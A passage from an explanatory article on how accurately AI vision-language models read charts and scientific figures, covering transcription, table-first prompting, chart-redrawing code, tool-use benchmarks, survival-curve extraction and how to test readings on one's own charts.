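The diagram study separates two steps that a single accuracy score combines. The text has to contain the fact that the question needs, and the model has to use that fact correctly. Suppose a transcription keeps the needed fact 80% of the time, and the model uses it correctly 95% of the time. If the model can't answer without the fact, its accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

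or 76%. Exact source text always contains the fact, provided the question isn't about the figure's appearance, so the same model would score 95%. With only the transcription, even a perfect reasoner could not score above 80%, except by guessing. If it guessed correctly a quarter of the time when the fact was missing, the 76% would rise to 81%.

Transcription errors reduce accuracy more on questions that need several facts. To compare Ashby with Brook, the text must contain both values. If each is transcribed correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 61%. Replacing the image with the transcription would therefore help if the model made this comparison correctly from the image 50% of the time, but not if it did so 70% of the time.

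On the 240 flowcharts, excluding questions about missing labels, the model scored 85% from the source text and 28% from the transcription. By the same arithmetic, if the model used both texts equally well, the transcription contained what the question needed only about a third of the time. The two texts had different formats, so the true share may be different.

### Extracting a table while keeping the image

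A model can also transcribe a chart and keep the image, so it can still look up a colour the transcription left out or correct a value it misread. Das, Tarun and Mueller, in *Charts-of-Thought*, tested a prompt that does this in four steps. The model first lists the values on the axes and puts the data in a table. It then sorts the table, checks each value against the chart and corrects any errors, and answers from the corrected table.

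They tested the prompt in March 2025 on a version of the VLAT with new data. The numbers of correct answers out of 53, averaged over three attempts, were:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Table-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.3 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42.7 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 34.7 | 42.0 |

During development, removing the instruction to make a table reduced accuracy by 18%, and adding the check improved it by 14%. The prompt helped Claude most with reading specific values, raising its accuracy from 77% to 100%. But GPT-4.5 and Gemini did worse with it on treemaps, which show a hierarchy as rectangles inside other rectangles. A sorted table of sizes can easily omit which group each rectangle belongs to. Claude answered only half of the bar chart questions correctly with either prompt.

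Das and colleagues also gave Claude the 629 questions about bar and line charts that Bendeck and Stasko had used. With the table-first prompt and no data, Claude scored 70%. GPT-4V, an older model, had scored 31% without the data and 87% with it. Even a careful extraction by a newer model was therefore a poorer basis for answers than the actual numbers. Das and colleagues didn't run the ordinary prompt on these questions, so the result doesn't show how much of Claude's score came from making the table first.

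RECODE adds a stronger check. Instead of a table, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a program that should redraw the chart:

1. The model extracts the chart's text, divides the figure into panels and writes five candidate programs.
2. The system runs the programs and keeps the one whose picture differs least from the original, pixel by pixel.
3. The model compares the two pictures, lists the differences and writes five revised programs. The system again keeps the best, and can repeat this step.
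4. The model answers the question from the final program and the original image.

If the model reads a point as 72 when it lies at 75, a program that redraws the plot will place the point too low, which can reveal the error in a way that a table can't. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, Gemini's accuracy rose from 58% with the image alone to 73% with a program, and to 77% after two rounds of revision. On ChartQA, it rose from 89.4% to 93.2%.

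Shen and colleagues also had to tell the model not to use random numbers. Without that instruction, the model often wrote code that generated points with roughly the right distribution instead of the points in the chart. The resulting plot could look similar to the original, but any value read from the code would be invented.

The check is also fairly loose. After two rounds of revision, the average squared difference between the pixels had fallen by only 18%, so the redrawn charts still differed noticeably from the originals. A different font or margin can change more pixels than a small error in a line's height, so the program with the closest picture may not have the most accurate data. The method needs many more model calls than answering directly. Newer models score above 90% on CharXiv without it, so they have much less to gain there than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

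### How often rebuilding a chart fails

Programs that redraw simple charts are now easy for the best models, but complex figures are still difficult. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealChart2Code*, asked 14 models to redraw 1,016 figures made from real datasets, all of them composite or multi-panel charts. A panel of AI judges gave each result 0 to 2 points on eight criteria, including the layout, axes, colours and data pattern. A program that didn't run scored zero. For comparison, the last column gives the models' scores on an older test with simpler charts:

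| Model | Programs that ran | Average score out of 16 | Simpler charts, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.1% | 9.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.7% | 7.8 | 92.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.8% | 7.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.2% | 5.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.2% | 3.3 | 80.4 |

Even for the best models, between about one in eight and one in six programs failed to run, and the average result earned only about half the available points. These models date from 2025, and the newest ones may do better. The score also drops for a wrong colour scheme or text style, which doesn't necessarily affect an answer about a value.

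A program that runs but draws the wrong figure may be more dangerous than one that crashes, because a crash is obvious. Most failures by the proprietary models were data-mapping errors, in which the figure had the right structure but a series was on the wrong axis or had the wrong appearance. Such a figure can look almost right while giving plausible but wrong values.

Giving the models the original data files didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro's programs ran only 68.7% of the time, and its score fell to 6.7. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell slightly, to 7.4. The files were large, so the programs had to process the data correctly before drawing anything, and the data was also graded more strictly in this version. Reproducing a figure from raw files is harder than answering a question from a small, finished table, so this result doesn't contradict the benefit of exact source text.

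In a separate task, a user pointed out errors in a chart and asked models to correct them. The models often fixed those errors but introduced new ones elsewhere. RECODE partly guards against this by comparing several revisions, but someone who asks for corrections in a chat should recheck the whole chart after each correction.

### Which input to use

**When the raw data is available,** a plot suits questions about the overall shape of a long, densely sampled series, and a table with labelled rows suits exact values, short series or sparse measurements. If both seem useful, they should come from the same version of the data, and the prompt should ask about the pattern directly. The better format has varied with the model and the task, so for repeated work it is worth testing both on a few cases with known answers.

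**When only an image is available,** it is best to keep it in the conversation. Asking the model for a table first is worthwhile for questions about several values, but the values that decide the answer need checking against the chart, including which series each one belongs to. Passing the table alone to another model makes sense only if someone has checked it and the question doesn't depend on colour or layout.

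**When the exact source text is available,** the model should have it and take every number from it. The model also needs the image if the question concerns the figure's appearance, and the text and image should come from the same version. It is usually worth asking a paper's author for a spreadsheet before spending time on a better transcription of the figure.

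## Letting the model crop, measure and compute

Keeping the image is more useful when the model can also run code on the image file. Many AI services and agents now allow this, so the model can crop out a panel, enlarge it, look up the colours of individual pixels and calculate with their positions.

Cropping can recover detail that was lost when the service shrank the image. If the model can open the original file of the twelve-panel figure and crop it to panel (b), 1 GWh takes up 20 pixels again, instead of the 3.6 left after resizing for GPT-4o. Enlarging a small original image spreads each mark over more patches, which can make the mark's position easier to identify, although it adds no detail.

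Looking up pixel colours bypasses the vision encoder, because the code reads each pixel's position and colour from the file and passes the result to the model as text. Correct coordinates in text helped the models in the scatter-plot experiments, and code can supply them for a real plot. But the model still has to choose the right panel, line and ticks for the code to measure.

### The steps of a measured reading

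Suppose the model has cropped panel (b) at its original size, 1,440 × 1,350 pixels, and has to find Brook's electricity use in 2020. It counts pixel rows from the top of the image and columns from the left.

1. Find two ticks on each axis. The ticks for 30 and 40 GWh are at rows 550 and 350. The ticks for 2015 and 2024 are at columns 200 and 1,280, so each year takes up 120 columns and 2020 is at column 800.
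2. Find the mark. The code searches column 800 for orange pixels and finds them in rows 426 to 434. The middle of the line is at row 430.
3. Interpolate. Row 430 is six tenths of the way from row 550 to row 350, so the linear formula gives 36 GWh. The model has to recognise a logarithmic axis itself and use the other formula.
4. Check against the picture. The code draws a cross at column 800, row 430, and horizontal lines through the two ticks. The model then looks at the result to see whether the cross lies on Brook's line and the horizontal lines meet the ticks labelled 30 and 40.

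A 2-pixel error in the line's position would change this answer by only 0.1 GWh. Choosing the wrong pixels is a bigger risk. Brook's line is dashed, so column 800 might fall in a gap, and the only orange pixels in that column could belong to the legend. Where two lines cross, one can hide the other. The edges of a line also blend into the background, so the code has to accept a range of colours, and a range that is too wide may include pixels from a neighbouring line.

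The last step can catch these mistakes if the model checks what the cross is on. A person can ask for the marked-up picture and make the same check in a few seconds.

### One protein spot, three methods

*VIALS-AA* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, includes an example of three models attempting such a reading. The company tested current models, equipped with code execution and image inspection tools, on the 161 tasks in *VIALS*, the life-science benchmark.

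The example uses an image of a gel, which separates proteins by size. Each protein appears as a spot whose height in the image indicates its molecular weight in kilodaltons (kDa). Bands of known weight, called a ladder, serve as the ticks. The models had to find spot 22 in an image of only 412 × 409 pixels and estimate its weight range. The correct answer was 40–50 kDa.

GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in six turns. It opened the image, enlarged it once to four times its size and looked again, without taking any measurements.

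Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, in 18 turns. It cropped the area around the spot, measured the ladder, drew reference lines, increased the contrast and interpolated on a logarithmic scale. It calculated a weight for each object that might mark the position:

| Object | Pixel row | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the printed label "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 kDa |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa |
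| Centre of the faint spot | 172.0 | 48.7 kDa |
| Lower edge of the spot | 174.0 | 48.1 kDa |

Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, viewed images 20 times and wrongly answered 50–70 kDa. In its last picture, it circled the printed label and the tip of the arrow instead of the spot. It used both to justify its answer, and Artificial Analysis infers that it based the range on them. The label is only 13 pixel rows above the spot, but the 50 kDa line runs between them, so measuring the label more precisely would not have corrected the answer.

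Claude's list of candidates is useful because it shows whether the answer depends on which object the model chose. If every candidate had been between 40 and 50 kDa, confusing the label with the spot would not have mattered. But one task can't show which method works best in general.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

In VIALS-AA, each model attempts every task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are correct. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 tasks (64%), practically tied with GPT-6 Astra at 101.

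These scores aren't estimates of how well the models read plots, because the tasks include gels, microscope images, evolutionary trees, maps of DNA molecules and drawings of chemical structures. The category closest to ordinary data plots is flow cytometry, which measures the properties of individual cells, and it makes up only 14% of the tasks.

Many tasks also require specialist knowledge. On one cytometry plot, Claude Opus 5, working without tools, had to place a boundary between two groups of living cells. The correct boundary was at 1 million, but the model answered 100,000, which separated living cells from debris. Measuring more precisely would not have helped, because the model had chosen the wrong groups.

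Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, so they would score about the same if one success were enough. Under the strict scoring, Kimi solved only 45% of the tasks all three times, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, Kimi failed at least one attempt on about 40% and GPT-6 Astra on about 16%. These figures imply that average accuracy on a single attempt is roughly 55–65% for Kimi and 67–71% for GPT-6 Astra.

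A person can check for this kind of instability by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may all repeat the same mistake.

Asking a model how confident it is appears to be less useful. *VIALS* asked models without tools to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and for most models, answers rated 4 or 5 were more accurate than the rest. But even the best model got only about 30% of these answers right.

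### Whether more tool calls help

A long series of crops and measurements is weak evidence that an answer is right, even if it makes the answer look carefully checked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59% on VIALS-AA, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Artificial Analysis also found that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools. Limiting tool calls wouldn't necessarily make a model more accurate, because a weaker model may need more attempts to find the same information.

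Extra work can be expensive, with the average cost per task ranging from $0.02 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged $0.06, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost about thirty times as much and scored only 2 points higher.

Older models had trouble using image tools at all. *Beyond Seeing* introduced VisualToolBench, a broader test in which models can edit an image with code and look at the result. The best model, a version of GPT-5, passed only 18.7% of the tasks. Image editing helped OpenAI's models but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, models could make up to 20 tool calls per task, while the human reference solutions typically needed fewer than five. Scale AI analyzed three models and attributed 71–82% of their mistakes to visual perception.

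Training a model to use tools more often may not solve this. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that models improved only marginally when they explored few alternatives early in training, however often they used tools. Encouraging more varied exploration at that stage gave better results, even when the trained model rarely used tools.

### The same model with and without tools

Because every model in VIALS-AA had tools, its scores don't show how much the tools contributed. The original *VIALS* study from August 2026 tested seven models both ways. In one condition, the model answered directly from the image. In the other, it could repeatedly crop, enlarge, transform and measure the image with code. Most models ran in a harness called OpenCode, and some also ran in their maker's own harness. The percentages below are averages over three attempts, so they aren't comparable with the VIALS-AA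 scores:

| Model and harness | Without tools | With tools | Increase in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times |
| Grok 4.6, OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times |
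| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285 times |
| GLM-4.6V, OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

Tools more than doubled the accuracy of several models, but the benefit depended on the model and the harness. GLM-4.6V did worse with tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenCode, but used more than three times as many tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 285 times as many tokens with tools as without and gained 14 points, while Kimi K3 used 28 times as many and gained 43.

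The researchers conclude that the models already had much of the scientific knowledge they needed but couldn't apply it by looking at the image directly. They call this the perception gap. The errors fit this explanation. Without tools, counting mistakes were the most common kind, making up 28–42% of each model's errors, and code can help with counting. But the models with tools also had far more tokens for reasoning, so better perception may not account for the whole gain. A fairer comparison would let the models without tools reason at similar length.

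Even the best combination of model and tools failed to solve about a third of the tasks. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to misread scientific conventions and missing specialist knowledge, as in the cytometry example.

On CharXiv's reasoning questions, the gain from tools is smaller. The wiki page *claude fable 5 mythos 5* lists these launch results for Anthropic's models:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
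|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5% | 89.9% |

Tools removed about 41% of Claude Fable 5's errors and 48% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Both models made few errors without tools, so neither could gain as many points as the models in the VIALS study. CharXiv also requires little precise measurement, so Chartography would be a better test of measuring tools. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes Chartography among its image tests and has no section on CharXiv.

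### Improving the program around the model

Changing the code around a model can also raise scores without giving the model any new way to inspect the image. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart analysis via autonomous evolution* (Dubey, Rana and colleagues, October 2026) kept three small open-weight models fixed and changed only the code that prompted them and processed their answers.

The researchers began with a deliberately plain program that had a simple prompt, allowed long answers and did no clean-up. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the program and six questions the program had failed, and Gemini proposed a change. Gemini could edit the instructions, the hints for each type of question, the maximum answer length and the clean-up code. The system tested each new version and kept the best ten to build on. After 25 rounds, the researchers used the version that had scored highest on a separate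 set of questions.

Across the three models and four chart benchmarks, average accuracy on descriptive questions rose from 16.6% to 41.3%. The gains varied widely:

| Model and benchmark | Plain program | Improved program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, ChartQA | 0.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, CharXiv | 38.3% | 66.4% |
| InternVL3, ChartQA | 49.5% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3, PlotQA | 10.9% | 13.5% |
| SmolVLM2, CharXiv | 35.2% | 37.5% |

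Much of the improvement came from the format of the answers. The grading accepted only exact matches, so if the key had "36", the answer "Brook used 36 GWh" could be marked wrong. Removing the extra words would make it correct, although the model had read the chart no better. Dubey and colleagues found the largest gains where the plain program produced long or badly formatted answers. Where the answers were already short and clean, as with SmolVLM2 on CharXiv, accuracy rose by only 2 or 3 points, which is the best indication of how little the method helped with perception.

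But format can't explain every correction. In one published example, the plain program gave the highest tick on an axis as 58, and the improved one correctly gave 60. Removing extra words wouldn't change 58 to 60, so the new instructions or hints must sometimes have changed the value the model gave. The study doesn't report how often this happened. Regrading the original answers while ignoring extra words and units would show how much of the gain came from format alone.

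The largest gain is also uncertain. Qwen3-VL-2B with the plain program scored 0.5% on all of ChartQA's descriptive questions but 38.3% on a sample of 128, and the study doesn't explain the difference. On that sample, a program the researchers tuned by hand scored 56.3%, and the best automatically improved versions scored 58.6%, or three more questions correct. On a sample of 64 reasoning questions, the hand-tuned program scored 17.2% and the best automatic version 14.1%.

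Short, consistent answers are useful when software processes thousands of them. They also take less time to generate, and the fastest improved program handled 3.8 times as many questions per second as the plain one. Someone reading one chat reply gains much less, because "Brook used 36 GWh" is as useful to them as "36".

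## Using plot-reading models in data analysis

The task affects how much harm a misread plot does and how easily someone can catch the error. An agent that has drawn a plot still has the underlying data to check against. Someone extracting numbers from a published figure often has only the image. Someone who asks for a summary of a report's charts will probably read the summary and skip the charts.

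### Agents that inspect their own plots

An agent that draws a plot from a dataset doesn't need to estimate values from the picture, because it can compute a maximum, a slope or the difference between two towns' values from the data. The answer will be exact if the code is right. The plot is useful for noticing things nobody thought to check for, such as a group of points that doesn't fit the rest of the data.

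The most likely error is therefore an omission. The best models scored only 16% on bluffbench2, and a missed fault is hard to catch because the description sounds normal and contains no wrong number. A false statement about a trend is easier to catch because code can test it. If an agent writes that Brook's electricity use rose from 2015 to 2024, someone can have the agent fit a line to the yearly values and check whether the slope is positive.

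Code can also search for common faults once someone has listed them. Long runs of identical values suggest a stuck sensor, an unexpected change in the number of rows suggests a bad join, and very different ranges at two sites suggest mixed units. An agent can run these checks before it plots the data. It should also plot the raw points before adding a fitted line, since the models in Posit's tests noticed far fewer faults in plots with a fitted line.

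### Why Posit keeps its agent's steps short

During open-ended analysis, Posit Assistant runs a few pieces of code, summarises the results and suggests next steps. Posit designed it this way because it thinks a data scientist should mostly keep up with the agent and understand its work. The first bluffbench results prompted that view, and Posit still sees newer models miss subtle faults and surprising patterns in long, messy sessions. It therefore made its agents less autonomous than many others and lets users inspect the code and results.

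Suppose an agent works through 20 steps and overlooks some invalid cholesterol values in a plot at step 3. If nobody checks until the end, the 17 later steps may depend on those values. If the agent stops after every third step, a person can see the plot before any later step uses them. But the person has to look at the plot itself, because the agent's summary can't mention a fault that the agent missed.

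Posit has not published a comparison of short and long steps, so the benefit is a reasonable inference. Posit notes that running every conversation on a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5 would cost too much for most of its users, so the model in someone's session may be weaker than the one at the top of a leaderboard.

### What vendors' exams measure

Companies that sell data-analysis software also test models on their own exams. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* reports results for 71 models on 43 questions. GPT-4o passed 20, and by November 2026 four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, had passed all 43. The scores of three OpenAI models show what the exam covers:

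| Kind of question | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ambiguous questions | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Impossible requests | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Data quality | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Statistics traps | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hidden needles | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

None of the exam's six categories covers reading a picture. An agent with the data could probably answer most of the questions by writing code, without looking at a plot. The exam is therefore fair evidence that models have become better at analysing tables, but weak evidence that they can read plots. It is also small, and Plotly, which sells an analysis agent, wrote and graded it.

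Posit's claims about its own product deserve the same caution. Posit reports that Posit Assistant interprets counterintuitive plots better than another popular coding agent, which it doesn't name. Its finding that all models do badly on bluffbench2 is more credible because it reflects poorly on the models Posit Assistant uses, although it also supports Posit's cautious design.

### Extracting numbers from published figures

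Systematic reviews collect the studies on a question, and many include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results statistically. The numbers a reviewer needs sometimes appear only in a figure. It is worth searching the paper's text, tables and supplementary files for them before having a model read the figure.

For PlotGround, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the source data help an agent. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, answered 500 questions about biology papers. When given the figures, it came within 5% of the correct value on 90.0% of the questions, at an average cost of 41 cents per question. It took about 26 turns per question, cropping panels and usually measuring pixels. When given the source tables instead, it answered 97.4% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of 11 cents.

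Source data can be wrong too. While preparing the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that conflicted with the data their authors had deposited. In one, a bar ended at about 7.7, but the deposited value was 8.28. An agent that has both the figure and the data may not notice such a conflict. When Claude Code had both, it opened the table for 492 of the 500 questions and a figure for only 20. Reading one or two values from the figure is a quick way to check that the table belongs to it.

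### Error sizes for survival curves

Much of the research on figure extraction concerns survival curves, also called Kaplan–Meier curves. These show what share of a group is still alive, or free of some event, as time passes. The curve steps down at each death or event. Researchers rarely release the individual survival times, so reviewers try to reconstruct them from the plot.

*SurvdigitizeR* (Zhang, Rios and colleagues, 2024) provides a human baseline. A trained person digitized 60 simulated plots using Engauge Digitizer, and the researchers' image-processing program, which doesn't use a language model, digitized the same plots. *KMGen* (2026) uses an agent that writes extraction code for each plot. In *A low-cost LLM method to extract lifespan curves from published articles*, Debonneuil (2026) used a single prompt to a cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Figure format and the accuracy of AI-assisted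 reconstruction of Kaplan–Meier survival data*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the figure file and let it write code.

| Reader | Plots | Average error in survival (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained person | 60 simulated | 1.4 |
| SurvdigitizeR | Same 60 | 1.2 |
| KMGen | 32 simulated | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one prompt | 32 simulated | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one prompt | 7 panels from mouse studies | 1.6 |
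| GPT-5.6 Luna, one prompt | 14 images from fly, worm, vole and mouse studies | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with code | 64 simulated, as images | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with code | Same 64, as vector PDFs | 0.00003 |

The first two rows give root-mean-square errors, which count large errors more heavily than a plain average does. The person's plain average error was therefore at most about 1.4 points. Neither Debonneuil nor Li and colleagues had people digitize the same figures as the model, so the table allows only a rough comparison. It suggests that a cheap model is nearly as accurate as a trained person, and that an agent with code can be much more accurate on clean plots.

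Li and colleagues' plots were very clean, with two curves each and a complete table of how many people remained in the study. Two sessions with images produced no patient records, and the researchers replaced them with new runs. Debonneuil's published figures are a better guide to ordinary work. Debonneuil also ran KMGen's instructions on five plots. KMGen's average error was 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the single prompt, but it cost $2.88 a plot, while the prompt cost less than a cent.

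In the last row of the table, the agent hardly had to read a picture, because a vector PDF stores each line as coordinates and the agent extracted them from the file. A screenshot contains only pixels, and saving it as a PDF did not restore the accuracy. Someone who wants numbers from a paper should therefore give the agent the publisher's original PDF and ask it to look for stored coordinates first. This requires an agent that can open files and run code.

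### How one extraction method flags its errors

Debonneuil's method has a built-in check:

1. The software sends each figure to the model twice with the same prompt, which asks for the axes and for every drop in each curve.
2. It draws both readings back onto the image and keeps the one whose points lie closer to the printed lines.
3. It flags the figure for a person if the readings disagree, if a curve stops suspiciously early, if fewer than 70% of the points land on printed lines, or if the figure doesn't look like a survival plot.

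Debonneuil tried this on a random sample of articles about ageing, which contained 99 usable survival figures from 1961 to 2021. The model read 96 correctly, and the software flagged all three failures. It also flagged 26 of the correct figures, so a person would have had to check 29 of the 99. None of the 70 unflagged figures had a problem, but the true failure rate among such figures could be as high as 4%. Claude first judged by eye whether each reading was correct, and Debonneuil then checked its verdicts, but both could have missed small errors.

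All three failures affected whole curves. One curve stayed at 100% until its last death, and in two figures the model left out a curve. Drawing the reading back onto the figure won't automatically reveal a missing curve, because the points on the remaining curves can all still lie on printed lines. A person can catch this error by comparing the number of extracted curves with the number in the figure.

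### Errors in other kinds of figures

In many reviews, choosing the wrong value is as much of a risk as misreading the right one. *Evaluating LLM-Based Extraction of Meta-Analytic Data from Scientific Papers* (Gulikers, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini models on extracting 965 numbers from 56 papers about learning with social robots. The models had the most difficulty with papers that reported the numbers mainly in figures. In 17 papers, they repeatedly had trouble identifying the right experimental condition. They did better when the prompt named the condition, which suggests that many of their errors came from picking the wrong group. Such an error puts a believable number in the wrong row, so the prompt should name the group, outcome and time point.

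Models extract data less reliably from crowded figures. *Assessing the performance of multimodal large language models in experimental information extraction* reports that models extracted data accurately from most simple scatter plots, and that dense points and unclear axes or legends caused most errors. Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, tested five models on 175 real panels and 300 synthetic charts. On dense scatter plots, every model's later points were less likely than its earlier ones to match a real point.

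Goel and colleagues tested whether output order affected accuracy by mirroring the synthetic charts, so that points the models had listed last came first. All five models were less accurate on points that came late in the output. In long outputs, models also copied earlier series, invented regular grids and placed points in empty areas. Asking for one series or one part of the plot at a time might reduce these errors, although the study's abstract doesn't report testing this. Plotting the extracted points beside the original would make an invented grid easy to spot.

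Several tools for automating reviews still need people to extract or check values from figures. *MacAma* has researchers extract the values with graphing software because those values directly determine the result of the meta-analysis. *meta-pipe* (2026) states that its pipeline cannot reliably extract values from figures. *PlotPick* does extract them, but warns that a person must check every value against its source.

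### How accurately people digitize figures

People can read plots very accurately with digitizing software. In *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function*, researchers digitized 80 values from their own earlier papers using WebPlotDigitizer, with an error of 0.85%. The reviewers who checked PlotGround's questions used the same software. They flagged 131 of the 1,205 questions for all reasons combined, so at least 89% of their readings were within 2% of the proposed answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, was within 2% on 73.8% of the questions that remained. This comparison somewhat favors the reviewers, because they had a measuring tool and the model only looked at the image.

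A single person's reading is not a perfect standard for judging a model. *PlotPick* cites a study in which two people extracted data from figures in clinical trials. Their readings agreed with the trial authors' data 75% and 73% of the time when they used software, and 66% and 69% when they read by eye. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a check of 201 systematic reviews, in which 66.8% of the meta-analyses contained at least one extraction error, counting all kinds of error and not only those in measurement.

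A reading of a survival curve can be checked against published numbers that don't depend on reading the curve. Many survival plots come with a table of the number of people still in the study at certain times, and the paper may also state the median survival and the number of deaths. *StochIKM* (Ke, Song and colleagues, 2026) accepts a reconstruction only if it reproduces the table exactly, follows the curve to within the image's resolution and fits the other published numbers. If none can, either the curve was misread or the paper contains an error.

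These checks catch errors that comparing curves can miss. When Li and colleagues removed the marks that show when people left a study, the agent still reproduced the curves from vector PDFs almost perfectly, but in 4 of 32 datasets its reconstruction had one death too many.

### Summaries of charts in reports

If a report comes with a spreadsheet, the agent should calculate changes, totals and rankings from it. If there is no spreadsheet, the agent can copy the values from the plot's printed labels and calculate from those. It only has to read values from the marks themselves, such as bars or points, when they are not in a spreadsheet or printed on the plot.

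The most likely serious error is a plausible but false comparison. A model might write that Brook used six times as much electricity as Ashby, because the axis started at 30, or that Ashby used more, because it swapped the lines. Asking for a table of readings with the summary makes such errors easier to catch. Each row should give the panel, series, date and value behind one statement. If the table gives 36 GWh for Brook and 31 for Ashby, anyone can see that "six times" is wrong. The table won't reveal swapped lines, but it shows which points to check on the chart.

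A long summary also gives small error rates many chances to matter. If each reading is correct with probability *a* and the errors are independent, then *n* readings are all correct with probability *a*ⁿ:

| Accuracy of one reading | 5 readings | 20 readings | 60 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.7% | 99% | 94% | 84% |

If a model reads each value from a plot correctly 95% of the time, a summary or meta-analysis that depends on 20 readings will be free of errors only about 36% of the time.

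Errors often cluster within a chart, because a misread axis affects every value. If a model misreads the axis on 5% of charts and makes no other mistakes, 20 readings from one chart are all correct 95% of the time and probably all wrong the other 5%. On average, one reading in 20 is wrong, but a person can find the errors by checking one value per chart.

### An acceptance test on one's own charts

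Published scores can't replace a test on the charts someone actually uses. Such a test takes five steps:

1. **Choose charts with known data.** They should match the real work in type, number of panels, image size and crowding. Charts redrawn from private or altered data are best, because a model may remember published ones.
2. **Pick the values before seeing any answers.** Include points between ticks, small values, thin marks and places where lines cross.
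3. **Set a tolerance for each chart.** It should depend on how the numbers will be used.
4. **Run each question several times in new conversations.** Use the same model, prompt, tools and image format as in the real work.
5. **Record the step at which each error occurred.** Ask for the panel, series, date and nearest ticks as well as the value.

On the electricity chart, Brook's lead over Ashby in 2020 is 5 GWh. With a tolerance of 1 GWh, two acceptable readings can put the lead between 3 and 7 GWh. With a 5% tolerance, Brook's reading could be off by 1.8 GWh and Ashby's by 1.55 GWh, which could put the lead between about 1.7 and 8.4 GWh. The 5% tolerance would be too loose for deciding whether the lead exceeds 2 GWh.

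The record of errors might look like this, with invented values for the other years:

| Question | True value | Answer | What went wrong | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brook, 2020 | 36 | 31 | Gave Ashby's value | Legend matching |
| Brook, 2017 | 27 | 29 | Gave Brook's value for 2018 | Point location |
| Ashby, 2022 | 33 | 30 | Gave the nearest tick | Axis conversion |

To address the first error, the prompt could describe Brook's line as dashed and orange. For the second, the agent could mark on the image which point it used. For the third, it could measure the pixels with code. Any change to the prompt or tools is best tested on new charts, because a prompt tuned to the old ones may not help with others.

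### What 60 correct readings show

Suppose a model has a true error rate of *p*. The probability that it gets *n* independent readings right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a model makes no errors in 60 readings, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. With no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of readings, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 correct readings in a row. A single error in 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%.

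The calculation requires independent readings. Sixty values from 60 different charts come much closer to this than 60 values from three charts, which aren't independent because one misread axis could spoil 20 of them. Reading 20 values three times each doesn't give 60 independent readings either. Repeated runs are still worthwhile, because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time, as Kimi K3.1 Pro often did in VIALS-AA. The researcher should count these runs separately from the number of charts.

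A test result also applies only to the model and set-up that produced it. *PlotPick* used a preview version of a Gemini model that Google scheduled for shutdown in May 2026, so nobody could repeat the run under that model name after the shutdown. It is worth keeping the test charts and repeating the test whenever the model changes.

### Why agreement can hide a shared error

Repeating a question and combining the answers helps reduce random errors. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) had models extract each chart's data table up to 20 times and took the median of each value. This raised one model's score on a set of unlabelled charts from 35.1 to 43.2 out of 100, and four other models' scores by 0.8 to 3.3 points.

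The median can't remove an error that occurs every time. A reading can be split into parts:

reading = true value + shared bias + random error

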